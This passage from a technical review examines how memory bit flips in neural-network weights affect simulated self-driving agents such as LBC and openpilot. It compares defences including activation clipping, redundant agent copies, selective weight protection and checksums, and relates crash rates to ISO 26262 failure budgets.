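The two results are also more similar than they seem, because the ranking did little to raise openpilot's crash rate in 2024 as well. It was effective at finding flips that caused crashes in LBC and hazards in openpilot. Running the 2024 flips in the 2026 scenarios would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the type of flip.

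### Worst-case and average crash rates

A crash rate for selected faults and one for random faults answer different questions. The average crash rate after a fault is

average = Σ P(f) × C(f)

where *P(f)* is the probability that a physical fault is fault *f*, and *C(f)* is the share of drives with that fault that end in a crash. Random injection estimates the whole sum, on the assumption that all faults are equally likely. A guided search looks for faults with a high *C(f)* and ignores how likely they are. Bires and colleagues draw the same line between methods that estimate a failure rate with a stated margin of error and methods that look for the most sensitive parts of a network.

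The crash rate for the most damaging faults can be far higher than the average over all faults. Supercombo has about 17 million billion pairs of bits. If flipping any of a million of these pairs always caused a crash, those pairs would add less than one in ten billion to the average crash rate (own arithmetic). If flipping just one bit were enough, there would be many more dangerous pairs, because that bit would be dangerous in combination with any other. Even then, STAFI's 85.5 percent would not indicate how likely a cosmic ray is to cause a crash.

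The worst case matters more if someone corrupts memory deliberately, or if engineers want to know which weights most need protection. But a search only sets a lower bound on how bad faults can be. STAFI examined 100 weights, and its score kept rising as it flipped more bits, so worse faults may well exist. A search that finds no damaging faults also doesn't prove that a network is safe.

A tester can search for dangerous faults and still estimate the average crash rate by using importance sampling. The tester picks faults that seem likely to be dangerous more often, records how much more often, and corrects for it afterwards. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 double-flip injections and includes the top exponent bit in half of them. If 240 of those 500 runs and 16 of the other 500 end in a crash, the raw crash rate is 25.6 percent. But only 6.25 percent of all double flips include the top exponent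 bit, so the corrected average is 0.0625 × 48% + 0.9375 × 3.2%, or 6 percent (own calculation with example values).

*ISimDL* (2023) applied importance sampling to neural networks outside a driving loop. Its selected faults were up to 15 times as likely to be critical as faults chosen uniformly at random, and it needed fewer than 100 faults to reach this level. DriveFI, Taylor-guided injection and STAFI instead select only the top-ranked faults. Lower-ranked faults have no chance of selection, so no correction can turn these methods' crash rates into an average over all faults.

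## Which software defences lower the crash rate?

Range restriction, which clips abnormally large activations, cut LBC's crash rate from 100 percent to zero for two of the four faults that Schmedding and colleagues tested in repeated drives. It hardly helped against the other two, which were close to the network's output. Other defences hand control to the driver, compare two copies of the agent or protect selected weights, but researchers have mostly evaluated them on measures other than crashes. Neither Schmedding and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tried the simpler approach of regularly checking the weights in memory and reloading any that have changed.

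### Clipping activations in LBC

Schmedding and colleagues protected LBC with an existing range-restriction method called Ranger, which works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, the undamaged network drives, and the developers record the smallest and largest activations at chosen points in the network.
2. They insert a clipping layer at each of these points, for example after a convolutional layer, and give it the two recorded values as limits.
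3. On the road, the clipping layer replaces any activation above the upper limit with that limit, and any below the lower limit with the lower one.

Suppose a layer's activations stay between 0 and 12 in the fault-free drives. Flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.05 into 1.7 × 10^37, and an input of 2 then produces an activation of about 3.4 × 10^37. Ranger reduces this to 12, which is still wrong but small enough for later layers to outweigh. If the next layer sums 4,608 products from 512 channels, only nine come from the damaged channel (own calculation with example values), so the network has in effect lost one channel.

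The results for the four faults were as follows:

| Layer with the fault | Lane crossings without Ranger | Lane crossings with Ranger | Crashes without Ranger | Crashes with Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 92.5% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 53.3% | 32.7% | 84.7% | 78.4% |

The small improvement in layer 38 may be due to chance. Schmedding and colleagues don't state the number of runs. With 100 runs each, a difference of up to about 11 percentage points would be within the range of chance (our calculation).

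Clipping fails near the output because no later layers remain to outweigh the clipped value. Schmedding and colleagues explain that the output then becomes the limit itself, which is far from the correct value. In LBC, if a fault pushes nearly every cell of a heat map to the same limit, the map is flat, and the average position of its cells is the middle of the image. The waypoint then stays there whether the road goes straight or bends.

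This weakness matters little for random faults in LBC, because layers 37 and 38 are probably in the command branches, which have only 1,280 of the 21 million weights. Developers could also protect the branches by keeping a spare copy of their weights, which would take up just 5 kilobytes (own arithmetic).

A more serious limitation is that Ranger clips only activations outside the recorded range. A flip in a lower exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.05 into 0.8, and the resulting activations may well stay within that range. In openpilot, flips that did not affect the top exponent bit caused at least 70% of handovers to the driver, so clipping might help less there, but Schmedding and colleagues tested Ranger only in LBC.

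Schmedding and colleagues recorded Ranger's activation limits in cloudy weather only. When they corrupted the 500 most important weights, Ranger reduced the harm on a straight road, on a curve and at an intersection in every kind of weather they tried, most clearly in cloudy weather. A low sun or a wet road could produce larger activations in an undamaged network, and Ranger would clip these too. Recording the limits in more kinds of weather would avoid clipping normal values, but wider limits would also let larger errors through. Fault-free drives with Ranger in rain and at sunset would show whether the clipping itself causes harm.

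### openpilot's checks and a late driver

openpilot's checks do not correct a faulty output but return control to the driver. Schmedding and colleagues recorded three kinds of alert, none of which appeared in the golden runs:

| Share of runs with this event | Random weights | Top 500 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: planner finds no feasible path | 19.8% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| Alert: steering reaches its limit | 1.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
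| Alert: communication error | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Control returns to the driver | 21.4% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| At least one hazard | 2.6% | 10.8% | 22.7% |

Handovers as a whole fell only slightly, so the drop in planner alerts exaggerates how much protection openpilot lost. But hazards became almost nine times as common. There were about eight handovers for every run with a hazard with random faults, and fewer than one with faults in the top 50 weights (own arithmetic). The checks evidently miss more of the dangerous faults then.

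A planned path that curves smoothly into the next lane triggers no planner alert, because the car can follow it. Developers could add a check that compares the path with the lane lines, since Supercombo computes both. However, most of the highest-ranked weights are in early layers, which all the outputs share. A fault there could shift the path and the lane lines together, and the check would then miss it.

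If a share *p* of the handovers in the random campaign came too late to prevent a crash, openpilot's crash rate would be roughly

0.1% + 21.4% × p

If a driver failed in one handover out of 20, the crash rate would rise from 0.1 to about 1.2 percent (own arithmetic). Schmedding and colleagues tested no real drivers, so the actual failure rate, *p*, is unknown.

A driver may have very little time to intervene. In the withdrawn paper by Zhao and colleagues, faults that steered the car to the left caused a hazard after 2.17 seconds on average and an accident after 2.86 seconds. For faults that made the car accelerate, the averages were 4.68 and 5.32 seconds. The gap between the average hazard and accident times is about 0.7 seconds or less in both cases. This gap is only a rough guide, because some runs with a hazard had no accident, but a driver who waits until the car is leaving its lane would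 probably be too late. An attentive driver may notice the first unusual movement of the wheel and gain a second or two. Zhao and colleagues also say that corrupted weights can delay or suppress openpilot's hazard warnings, but give no counts.

A Level 4 car cannot rely on a human driver to take over, so it needs a second system that can at least bring it to a safe stop, and a detector that activates this system in time.

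### Two copies that take turns

Running a calculation twice and comparing the results is an old way to detect hardware faults. *VAP* (2024), a paper on protecting autonomous machines, notes that when both runs use the same hardware, this method takes extra time and energy and can miss faults that persist. It can miss a corrupted weight, for example, because the network uses the wrong value in both runs and produces matching results.

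Jha, Cui and colleagues describe DiverseAV, an arrangement that needs less computing power, in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (2022). Two independent copies of the driving agent run on one computer and take alternate camera frames. Successive frames show almost the same road, so the copies should give similar steering, throttle and brake commands. The frames' bits, though, differ a great deal. If a grey pixel changes from 95 to 96 in each of its three colours, for example, 18 of its 24 bits flip. A defective arithmetic unit therefore tends to disturb the two copies differently. A temporary fault disturbs only one copy.

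DiverseAV raises an alarm if the two copies' commands differ too much over several frames. Jha and colleagues set the threshold from three long fault-free drives, with separate values for different speeds and accelerations, because the copies naturally disagree more when the car changes its plan. They tested DiverseAV in three dangerous situations in CARLA: a vehicle ahead brakes hard, a vehicle cuts in, and two other vehicles collide directly ahead. The agent came from Chen and colleagues. Schmedding and colleagues identify it as LBC, but this version had three cameras and four waypoints instead of one camera and five waypoints.

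DiverseAV detected about 87 percent of the dangerous faults in the graphics processor (a recall of 0.87). Its precision was also 0.87, so about 13 percent of its alarms were for faults that would not have endangered the car. It raised no alarm in any fault-free drive. A detector that looked for sudden jumps in the commands of a single agent had a recall of 0.52 and a precision of 0.17. The two copies need twice the memory but no additional processor, because each handles only half the frames.

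These results cover detection but not crashes after an alarm, when Jha and colleagues assume that a fail-back system brings the car to safety. They injected faults only into the computing units because they assumed that ECC protects the memory. DiverseAV could plausibly detect a corrupted weight too, since each copy keeps its own weights and a bit flip would affect only one copy. The two copies would then disagree repeatedly until someone reloaded the weights. Nobody seems to have tested this with bit flips in LBC's weights.

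### Re-running the most vulnerable modules

Autoware, an open-source driving system, has many separate modules for tasks such as locating the car, detecting objects and planning. In *BRAUM*, Gan, Whatmough and colleagues (2022) injected 14,196 errors into 23 of these modules while Autoware drove in CARLA. The errors imitated software bugs, attacks and bit flips in processor registers. For each module, the team measured how often an error reached the steering, throttle or brake commands.

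The rate was 100 percent for one decision module and 80.6 percent for a module called twist_gate, which is close to the final commands. It was zero for all the perception modules. Autoware combines camera detections with those from lidar, a laser scanner, and discards a camera detection that doesn't match. A driving agent that uses only cameras, such as LBC, cannot make this check, so this result does not apply to it.

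BRAUM concentrates its protection on modules whose errors reach the driving commands. It compares each new output with the last ten and runs the module again if the value is far outside their normal spread. It also replaces suspicious inputs. These measures reduced the share of errors that reached the commands from 80.6 to 8.3 percent for twist_gate, and from 36.3 to 7.6 percent for a module that sets the speed. Almost all the remaining failures in twist_gate were false alarms, in which BRAUM replaced a real sudden change with an average of earlier values, which could be dangerous in an emergency stop.

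Gan and colleagues did not measure crashes, and they point out that the car often recovers from a wrong command. BRAUM is also poorly suited to corrupted weights. Rerunning the module would use the same wrong weight, and an error that lasts longer than ten frames becomes part of the "normal" values used for comparison.

### Protecting selected weights or selected bits

A program could store every weight three times and take a majority vote, but this triples the memory. In *Aspis*, Schmedding and colleagues instead rank a network's weights by the same importance score they used for fault injection, and store redundant data only for the highest-ranked ones. The software can then correct those weights without repeating the network's calculations. The developer chooses how many weights to protect, which determines how much time and memory the protection uses.

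Aspis is mainly about image classification, and ranking weights by importance is less useful for reducing LBC's average crash rate. The 500 most important weights are 0.002 percent of the network, so random faults almost never hit them. Even if Aspis protected the top 1 percent of weights, and every fault in those weights would otherwise have caused a crash, the crash rate would fall by at most one percentage point, from 5.9 to 4.9 percent (own arithmetic). Selective protection is more useful against an attacker who targets important weights.

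Protecting selected bits would be more effective in LBC. The top exponent bit accounts for perhaps half of the crashes or more, and a copy of that bit for every weight would take up only 2.7 megabytes. If every weight in the trained network is below 2 in absolute value, the top exponent bit is always 0, so the program can reset any 1 it finds there without keeping a copy (own arithmetic).

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) measures which layers lose the most accuracy when bits flip, and protects only the highest bits of the weights in those layers with an error-correcting code. The check bits need no extra memory because SANAI stores them in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where a small change makes no noticeable difference. A secret key determines how SANAI scatters the weights over the code's blocks, which prevents an attacker from overwhelming one block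 with many flips.

SANAI worked at error rates far above those a particle strike would cause. With 12 percent of the bits flipped, a ResNet-18 classifier with 8-bit weights still recognised 93.1 percent of the images in a standard test, compared with about 95 percent without errors. A protected EfficientNet-B0, a smaller relative of openpilot's image network, lost more accuracy on a harder test, falling from 63.3 percent at an error rate of 1 percent to 53.2 percent at 12 percent.

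However, Rahaman and colleagues assumed in the random tests that errors occur only in the protected layers, which made up about a fifth of that ResNet-18, although a particle can strike any layer. In one of their attack tests, with 10 percent of the network protected, SANAI corrected every protected block, but accuracy stayed at 1.5 percent because of flips in the other 90 percent. They tested image classifiers and language models, but no driving agents.

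The evidence for the six defences therefore differs a good deal:

| Defence | Where the faults were | Tested by driving? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Weights of LBC | Yes | Lane crossings and crashes |
| openpilot's checks | Weights of Supercombo | Yes | Handovers, hazards and crashes |
| DiverseAV | Computing units | Yes | Detection of dangerous faults |
| BRAUM | Registers and module outputs | Yes | Errors in driving commands |
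| Aspis | Weights | Mainly image classifiers | Effect on classification |
| SANAI | 8-bit weights | No | Image accuracy and language-model scores |

### Checking the weights and reloading them

All these methods are meant to tolerate a wrong weight, work around it or correct it with extra data. But the correct weights are known exactly, because they should not change during a drive and an intact copy is in storage. The program can therefore compute a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, before the drive and again during it. If the two checksums differ, something in memory has changed.

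The simplest checksum adds up the stored weights as whole numbers. For example, three 8-bit weights stored as 13, 40 and 7 add up to 60. If a flip in the top bit turns 13 into −115, the sum changes to −68. An error confined to one weight always changes the sum, however many of its bits flip. The checksum therefore detects every fault that Schmedding and colleagues injected, including the triple flips that ordinary ECC can misidentify as a single error. Two flips in different weights can cancel out if one adds exactly what the other subtracts. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum that also depends on the position of each bit, makes such cancellation very unlikely. With 32 check bits, it misses about one in four billion random corruptions.

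The check has to read every weight, so its cost depends mainly on the memory. The table assumes that the computer can read 200 gigabytes a second and checks all the weights every 100 milliseconds, which is once per image for LBC (own arithmetic):

| Network | Size of the weights | Time for one check | Share of the memory's reading capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercombo | 23 MB | 0.1 ms | 0.1% |
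| LBC | 85 MB | 0.4 ms | 0.4% |
| Cinque, with 16-bit weights | 763 MB | 3.8 ms | 3.8% |
| A model of 20 GB | 20,000 MB | 100 ms | 100% |

Faults in LBC took one to two seconds to become hazards. A check run for every image would detect them in a tenth of that time or less, though the network may process one image with the wrong weight first. At a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car would be about 1.5 centimetres off its path after 100 milliseconds (own arithmetic).

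A 20-gigabyte model can't be checked this often, because the network also has to read the memory. If the check uses a tenth of the reading capacity, a full pass takes one second, and a fault that appears just after the check has passed its location goes undetected for that long. That is not much shorter than the 1.32 seconds that Zhao and colleagues reported for the fastest hazards. A designer could check the most sensitive layers more often, or have the hardware check each weight on its way to the arithmetic units. Rahaman and colleagues designed a circuit for the second approach that needed 0.41 percent more chip area and did not slow the network.

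The reload also has to be fast. At an assumed 1 gigabyte per second, reading all of LBC from storage takes 85 milliseconds, but reading a 20-gigabyte model takes 20 seconds. If each 1-megabyte block has its own checksum, the program can reload only the damaged block. This takes about one millisecond (own arithmetic), and the car can hold its last command for that long.

*Aspis* mentions two earlier methods, RADAR and structural coding, that use checksums for network weights to correct errors. A driving test is still missing. An easy one would be to repeat the random campaign in LBC, introducing each fault during the drive, and compare the crash rates with and without the checksum. The crash rate with the checksum should be close to that of the fault-free golden runs.

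Jha and colleagues object to detecting every error because most errors are harmless, so a car that stops for each one is often out of service for no reason. About 94 percent of the random faults in LBC had no recorded effect, and a checksum would report nearly all of these faults. The objection is strong if an alarm triggers an emergency stop or a handover to the driver, but much weaker if it only triggers a one-millisecond reload.

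### What a checksum cannot detect

A checksum of the weights cannot detect errors in the calculations that use them. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, of 2,400 injections into a graphics processor, 1.9 percent caused silent errors in the driving commands and 7.35 percent made the software crash or hang. None of the silent errors endangered the simulated car, but some made it misclassify objects for up to eight frames in a row, or about one second. Comparing two copies of the agent, as in DiverseAV, is better suited to detecting calculation errors. Clipping may also help if the error produces an abnormally large activation.

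Values that change during the drive have no fixed checksum either. These include the activations and the recurrent state that Supercombo passes from one frame to the next. A flip in the recurrent state could still affect the path after the program has restored every weight.

A checksum must be computed on the same copy of the weights that the network uses. Some processors keep weights in faster memory near the arithmetic units, and software often rearranges them before the network processes the first image. A checksum of the original file in main memory would miss an error in the rearranged copy.

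Reloading the correct weight doesn't repair a memory cell that always reads as 1, so the next check fails again. The program should then move the block to another part of memory and report the defect. An attacker who can change both the weights and the stored checksum could avoid detection, so the checksum needs stronger protection than the weights.

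## How far do the simulated results carry over to real cars?

The simulated crash rates are not estimates of how often a real car would crash after a memory fault. Some features of the experiments make the rates too high, such as the assumption that nothing reports the error. Others make them too low, such as drives that last only a minute or so. Nobody has measured how these effects balance out. The findings about how faults cause harm are more likely to carry over. For example, bit flips in a weight's exponent do more harm than flips in its fraction because of the number format, which is the same in a simulator and in a car.

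### Old agents and newer models

LBC dates from 2019, has one camera and no safety checks, and drives poorly for a real vehicle. Piazzesi and colleagues recorded collisions in 19 of its 120 fault-free drives. LBC's crash rate of 5.9 percent is probably too high for a Level 4 vehicle with several kinds of sensor and an independent emergency brake, which could avoid some of the collisions that follow a fault. openpilot's crash rate of 0.1 percent is probably too low for real traffic, because that rate depends on the driver reacting in time to every handover.

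Newer driving agents use much larger networks. Some are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. No published study seems to have corrupted the weights of such a driving model and counted crashes in a closed loop. The closest driving result is the small test of openpilot 0.10.3 in the paper that Zhao and colleagues withdrew.

For larger models, the best evidence comes from robot arms. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe their experiments as the first bit-flip attack on a model of this type. They flipped bits in models with about 3 to 7 billion weights, stored as 8-bit integers, and counted how often the arm completed its task. They either chose the bits at random or used gradients to select the most harmful ones:

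| Test | No fault | Random flips | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm | 88% | 80% (300 flips) | 0% (3 flips) |
| Real arm, with flips imitated in software | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 (100 flips) |

On the real arm, the difference between 14 and 16 successes could easily be due to chance. The test is one of the few to check simulated weight faults on a physical machine. Both in simulation and on the arm, random flips did little harm, but selected flips were disastrous. Models that output a movement directly failed after one to five selected flips, while those that refine a movement over several steps failed after about 100 to 300.

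Random flips did so little because an 8-bit weight can't jump to an enormous value. When Gao and colleagues used the bfloat16 format instead, flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight, chosen for its size, changed the arm's movement by 38 percent of its normal scale. Ten or more random flips in that format produced "not a number", the marker for an undefined result, which software can easily detect.

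LBC's 5.9 percent is therefore probably too high for a network with 8-bit weights, but there is no reason to assume the same for bfloat16. A larger network would also have more bit flips. One with 7 billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion bits, 82 times as many as LBC, so it would have about 82 times as many flips in the same kind of memory (own arithmetic), though each flip may be less likely to cause a crash.

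Success rates for robot arms can't be converted into crash rates. An arm that misses an object has failed its task, but a car that makes an error of similar size may stay in its lane or hit someone.

### Memory errors without a warning

Ordinary ECC would report the double flips that Schmedding and colleagues injected, but in their simulations no warning reaches the driving software. In a car with working ECC and a safe reaction to its warnings, only faults that escape the check can cause a crash:

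crash rate with ECC = crash rate without ECC × share of faults that escape

If ECC corrected or reported 99 of every 100 faults, LBC's crash rate would fall from 5.9 to about 0.06 percent per fault (own calculation with example values). This assumes that the faults ECC misses are no more harmful than the rest, but they may be slightly more harmful. ECC misses some triple flips, and these caused more hazards than double flips in LBC's most important weights. Even so, the published rates are much too high for a car that has ECC and responds to its error reports. How much too high they are depends on which faults occur in real memory.

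The time at which a fault begins can make the simulated crash rate too high or too low. Schmedding and colleagues load the corrupted weights before the drive, so every fault has the whole drive to cause a crash. A particle that strikes halfway through a real journey leaves less time. But real journeys are much longer than simulated ones, and a corrupted weight stays in memory until the software reloads it. If a fault causes a crash in 1 percent of one-minute stretches of driving, and these stretches are independent, the chance of a crash over half an hour is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26 percent (own calculation with example values).

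The starting time probably matters little for LBC, because its hazards appeared within two seconds. A longer drive would mainly reveal faults that are harmless on the test road but dangerous elsewhere. Openpilot's hazards developed more slowly, so short drives could miss a larger share of them.

### Errors outside memory

The experiments on weights also leave out defects in the circuits that do the calculations. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre graphics processor at the level of individual logic gates. They ran 63 small test programs, such as matrix multiplications, and compared the results with those of a fault-free chip. About 25,000 of the faulty runs gave wrong results without reporting an error, while 28,000 ended in a reported error or a hang.

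The errors looked quite different from a bit flip in a weight:

- About half of the wrong values (50.7 percent) had become zero.
- Only 1 percent were infinite or "not a number".
- Among the remaining wrong values, fewer than 40 percent had just one wrong bit, and the exponent bits were the least likely to be wrong.
- A defect in the circuits that schedule the work often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of the output of one of the chip's processing blocks.

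A network with such a defect would produce few of the very large activations that make exponent flips in weights dangerous. Instead, the defect could set large parts of a layer's output to zero. Clipping would not help much, because zero is usually within the normal range of activations. Tung and colleagues tested neither neural networks nor automotive chips, and nobody has yet turned their error patterns into crash rates. A crash rate for weight faults is still valid if it leaves out these defects, but it covers only part of the total risk from hardware.

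Yuan and Kurdahi tested faults in computing hardware by flipping bits in processor registers, which hold values during a calculation, while a driving system with separate modules ran in CARLA. Faults in the control module reduced the share of completed drives the most, because control outputs act directly on the vehicle, and faults in the perception module reduced it the least. By this measure, a test that corrupts only the network misses the most harmful location. However, control code like LBC's is tiny compared with 85 megabytes of weights, so a random memory fault would rarely hit that code.

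### Short drives in a simple world

Several features of the simulated drives also affect the crash rate:

| In the experiments | In a real car | Likely effect on the measured crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| LBC drives on one curved road | Much of the driving is straight | Too high |
| LBC has no vehicle ahead | Traffic leaves less room for error | Too low |
| STAFI starts faults at dangerous moments | A particle can strike at any moment | Too high |
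| openpilot receives rendered images | It receives the real images it was built for | Probably too high |
| The simulator waits for LBC's next command | The car keeps moving during a delay | Too low |

The effect of rendered images is the least certain of these. openpilot crossed a lane line in 10 percent of Schmedding and colleagues' fault-free drives, perhaps because the artificial images already made its task harder. If so, a fault could push it out of its lane more easily in simulation than on a real road. LBC learned to drive in the simulator, so it would have this problem only on a real road.

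The simulations also cover a narrow range of roads. The two CARLA towns that Piazzesi and colleagues used have basic layouts with only T-junctions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that environments beyond their four scenarios may reveal further risks.

None of the three studies reports how severe the crashes were. A run ends at the first collision, so scraping a barrier counts the same as hitting a wall at full speed. The difference in harm can be large, since a car at 35 mph has about 12 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 10 mph (own arithmetic). CARLA records the car's speed, so researchers could publish the speed at impact without more runs. Ending the run also leaves out any second collision, such as one after the car bounces back into traffic.

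Researchers can close part of the gap with hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the driving software runs on the computer that a vehicle would use while the simulator supplies the camera images. This reveals delays and scheduling problems that an ordinary simulation misses. Yuan and Kurdahi used Nvidia Jetson computers, which processed camera images 10 times a second and issued driving commands 100 times a second. They estimate that the equipment costs under $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car. A run takes about 12 minutes including set-up, so testing 1,000 faults would take 200 hours.

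Hegde and colleagues repeated ten faults on an embedded computer, and the results support using software injection as a substitute for faults on the real processor. However, the road, the traffic and the car's movements were still simulated. Nobody seems to have published crash or lane-departure rates for a real moving car with corrupted weights. Zhao and colleagues leave tests on real vehicles to future work.

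### The Toyota case

Schmedding and colleagues write that transient faults "have already contributed to vehicle crashes". Their only source is a news article, Yoshida's *Toyota Case* (2013). Zhao and colleagues cite the same article for "real-world incidents", along with two papers about deliberate bit-flip attacks on neural networks and graphics memory. Neither of those papers concerns road crashes, so both claims depend on the Toyota case.

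The article is about *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit that blamed a fatal crash on sudden acceleration in a 2005 Camry. According to Yoshida, it was the first among several hundred similar cases in which a jury heard extensive testimony from experts in embedded software. The jury found Toyota liable in October 2013. The case concerned engine throttle software and involved no neural network.

The plaintiffs' experts focused on a part of this software they called Task X, which set the throttle angle and handled cruise control. They argued that corrupted memory could stop Task X and leave the throttle open. The corruption could come from a bit flip or from a software bug, such as a program writing beyond the memory reserved for it. According to testimony described in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a mailing-list summary of the trial transcript, the control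 board had no hardware to detect and correct memory errors.

An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) disputes that a single bit flip would have been enough. The Camry had a second processor with a safety function called the Brake Echo Check. If Task X had stopped and the driver then pressed or released the brake, this check was designed to detect the inconsistency after about 200 milliseconds and force the throttle to idle. About three seconds later, it would stall the engine. The article points out that the expert's main theory therefore required both a specific bit flip and a simultaneous failure of the Brake Echo Check. Its author had not seen Toyota's source code, so the article criticizes the expert's reasoning but does not independently test the software.

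In an earlier official investigation, the U.S. road-safety agency NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for electronic causes of unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles, and published the results in February 2011. Over ten months, the engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, examined the circuits and exposed vehicles to strong electromagnetic radiation. They found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous acceleration at high speed. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), in a release now dated later than the study, names two mechanical defects as the only known causes: sticking accelerator pedals and pedals trapped under floor mats.

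In the release, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said that there was no electronic cause, while NASA's lead engineer said that his team had found no evidence of one. The engineer's more cautious statement leaves open the possibility of a rare fault that the tests didn't trigger. The plaintiffs' experts later described how such a fault might happen, but neither they nor NASA showed that a bit had flipped in the crashed car. The case is a good reason to protect memory in a safety-critical controller, but it doesn't show that a soft error has caused a crash or how a neural network drives with a wrong weight.

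### No known crash from a corrupted weight

No public investigation appears to have attributed a road crash to corrupted neural-network weights. This is only weak evidence that such crashes don't happen, because a soft error leaves very little trace after the computer restarts. A crash recorder that stores speed and pedal positions would show that the car steered into a barrier, but not what caused the network to output that path. An undamaged network can make the same mistake, so investigators would have no obvious reason to suspect the memory.

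To identify a corrupted weight as the cause of a crash, investigators would need a copy of the memory from the time of the crash, or a log of ECC warnings or failed checksums. Without such records, they cannot tell whether corrupted weights have caused any crashes.

### How carmakers test for hardware faults

Carmakers and chip companies deliberately inject faults. Tung and colleagues call this standard practice in automotive functional safety, which deals with dangerous failures of a vehicle's electronics, and cite large campaigns by Nvidia. These tests usually check whether the hardware or its diagnostic software detects a fault, and a fault can count as a failure even if no simulated car crashes.

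General Motors published an example in April 2026. Rai (2026), in *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles*, describes a device that takes the place of a camera and connects to the vehicle's computer through the same interface. It is built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The test has three steps:

1. The device generates a normal video stream from test patterns.
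2. The vehicle's computer tells it which fault to inject.
3. The device changes the data as they leave, without adding any delay, and engineers check how the computer responds.

The faults include wrong checksums, missing or shortened image lines, frozen frames, and broken or short-circuited connections. Real cameras can't produce most of these on command. Engineers previously had to either wait for a fault or disturb the cables by hand. The new device can repeat a fault at exactly the same frame. Rai reports faster debugging and better product quality but gives no detection rates.

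The device sends test patterns instead of road scenes, so it can't show how a camera fault would affect driving. Yuan and Kurdahi measured how missing frames affect driving with PilotNet, a small network that steers from camera images. With 1 percent of frames missing, the car completed every lane-following drive and 98 percent of its sharp turns. With 10 percent missing, it completed 90 percent of the drives and 85 percent of the turns.

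GM's device tests the path from the camera to the computer, not the network that interprets the images. A corrupted weight causes an error only when the network processes an image, so the camera data can still pass all of these checks.

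## What protection would safe operation on the road require?

The strictest limit in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, allows about one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. Random faults in the weights of a network as small as LBC would probably stay below that limit even without ECC. A network with ten billion weights could exceed it about tenfold, so it would need memory that detects nearly all errors and software that reacts to them. If nobody supervises the drive, the car also needs a second computer that can stop it.

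### From a crash rate to a failure rate

A crash rate under fault injection describes what happens after a fault has occurred. To judge a car, engineers also need to know how often faults occur:

dangerous failures per hour = uncorrected faults per hour × share of these faults that cause a crash

Hardware failure rates are measured in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the target for random hardware failures is 10 FIT at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL B and C. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) lists airbags and antilock brakes as examples of ASIL D, and brake lights and active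 suspension as examples of the lower levels. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day, 10 FIT would mean three or four dangerous failures a year across the fleet (own arithmetic).

The standard also has two coverage targets. For ASIL D, they are usually given as 99 percent for faults that are dangerous on their own and 90 percent for latent faults, which do no harm until another fault occurs. A broken ECC circuit is a latent fault, because the car drives normally until a bit flips.

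LBC's weights fill 0.68 gigabits, and 5.9 percent of the random double-bit faults in them caused a crash. If the whole budget of 10 FIT went to such crashes, the weights could have 10 / 0.059, or about 170 FIT, of uncorrected double-bit errors, which is about 250 FIT per gigabit. A model with 10 billion 16-bit weights fills 160 gigabits, so at the same crash rate it could have only about 1 FIT per gigabit (own arithmetic).

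No crash rate exists for a driving model of that size, but *RangeGuard* compares an image classifier with two language models. The classifier, ResNet-50, kept its accuracy up to a bit error rate of one in a billion, while the language models lost accuracy at rates 100 to 1,000 times lower. Larger models also have more bits that can flip. At the rates where accuracy began to suffer, about 4 weight bits were wrong in ResNet-50 and about 13 in the language model with 8 billion weights (own arithmetic), so a single flip is not clearly more harmful in the large model. None of these networks drives a car, so the 5.9 percent is only a placeholder.

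The weights can't use up the whole 10 FIT budget, because faults in the cameras, processors, power supply and steering electronics can cause the same dangerous failure. *On the Application of ISO 26262* gives the example of a control unit that uses 3 FIT, leaving the rest for other parts. The Ethos-U55 study divides the budget by chip area, which leaves between 0.12 and 0.27 FIT for a small neural-network processor. If a designer reserved 1 FIT for the weights, the limits would fall to 25 FIT per gigabit for LBC and 0.1 FIT per gigabit for the large model (own arithmetic).

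The calculation doesn't cover deliberate faults, because no failure statistics for memory chips can predict how often someone will attack.

### How often does memory fail?

The best field data come from data centres. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) corrected the results of their large study of DDR4, a common type of server memory, in *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*. Chips from the two manufacturers had fault rates of 72 and 96 FIT per chip. About 77 percent of the faults affected a single bit, and the rest affected several bits, often along a row or column of the chip. Faults that ordinary ECC cannot correct occurred at 17 and 23 FIT per chip. These rates are the totals minus the single-bit faults, so they count every multi-bit fault as uncorrectable. They may be slightly too high, because ECC can still correct a multi-bit fault that leaves only one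 wrong bit in each memory word.

The corrigendum gives rates per chip. If each chip holds 8 gigabits, a common size for DDR4, the rate of uncorrectable faults is 2 to 3 FIT per gigabit (own arithmetic).

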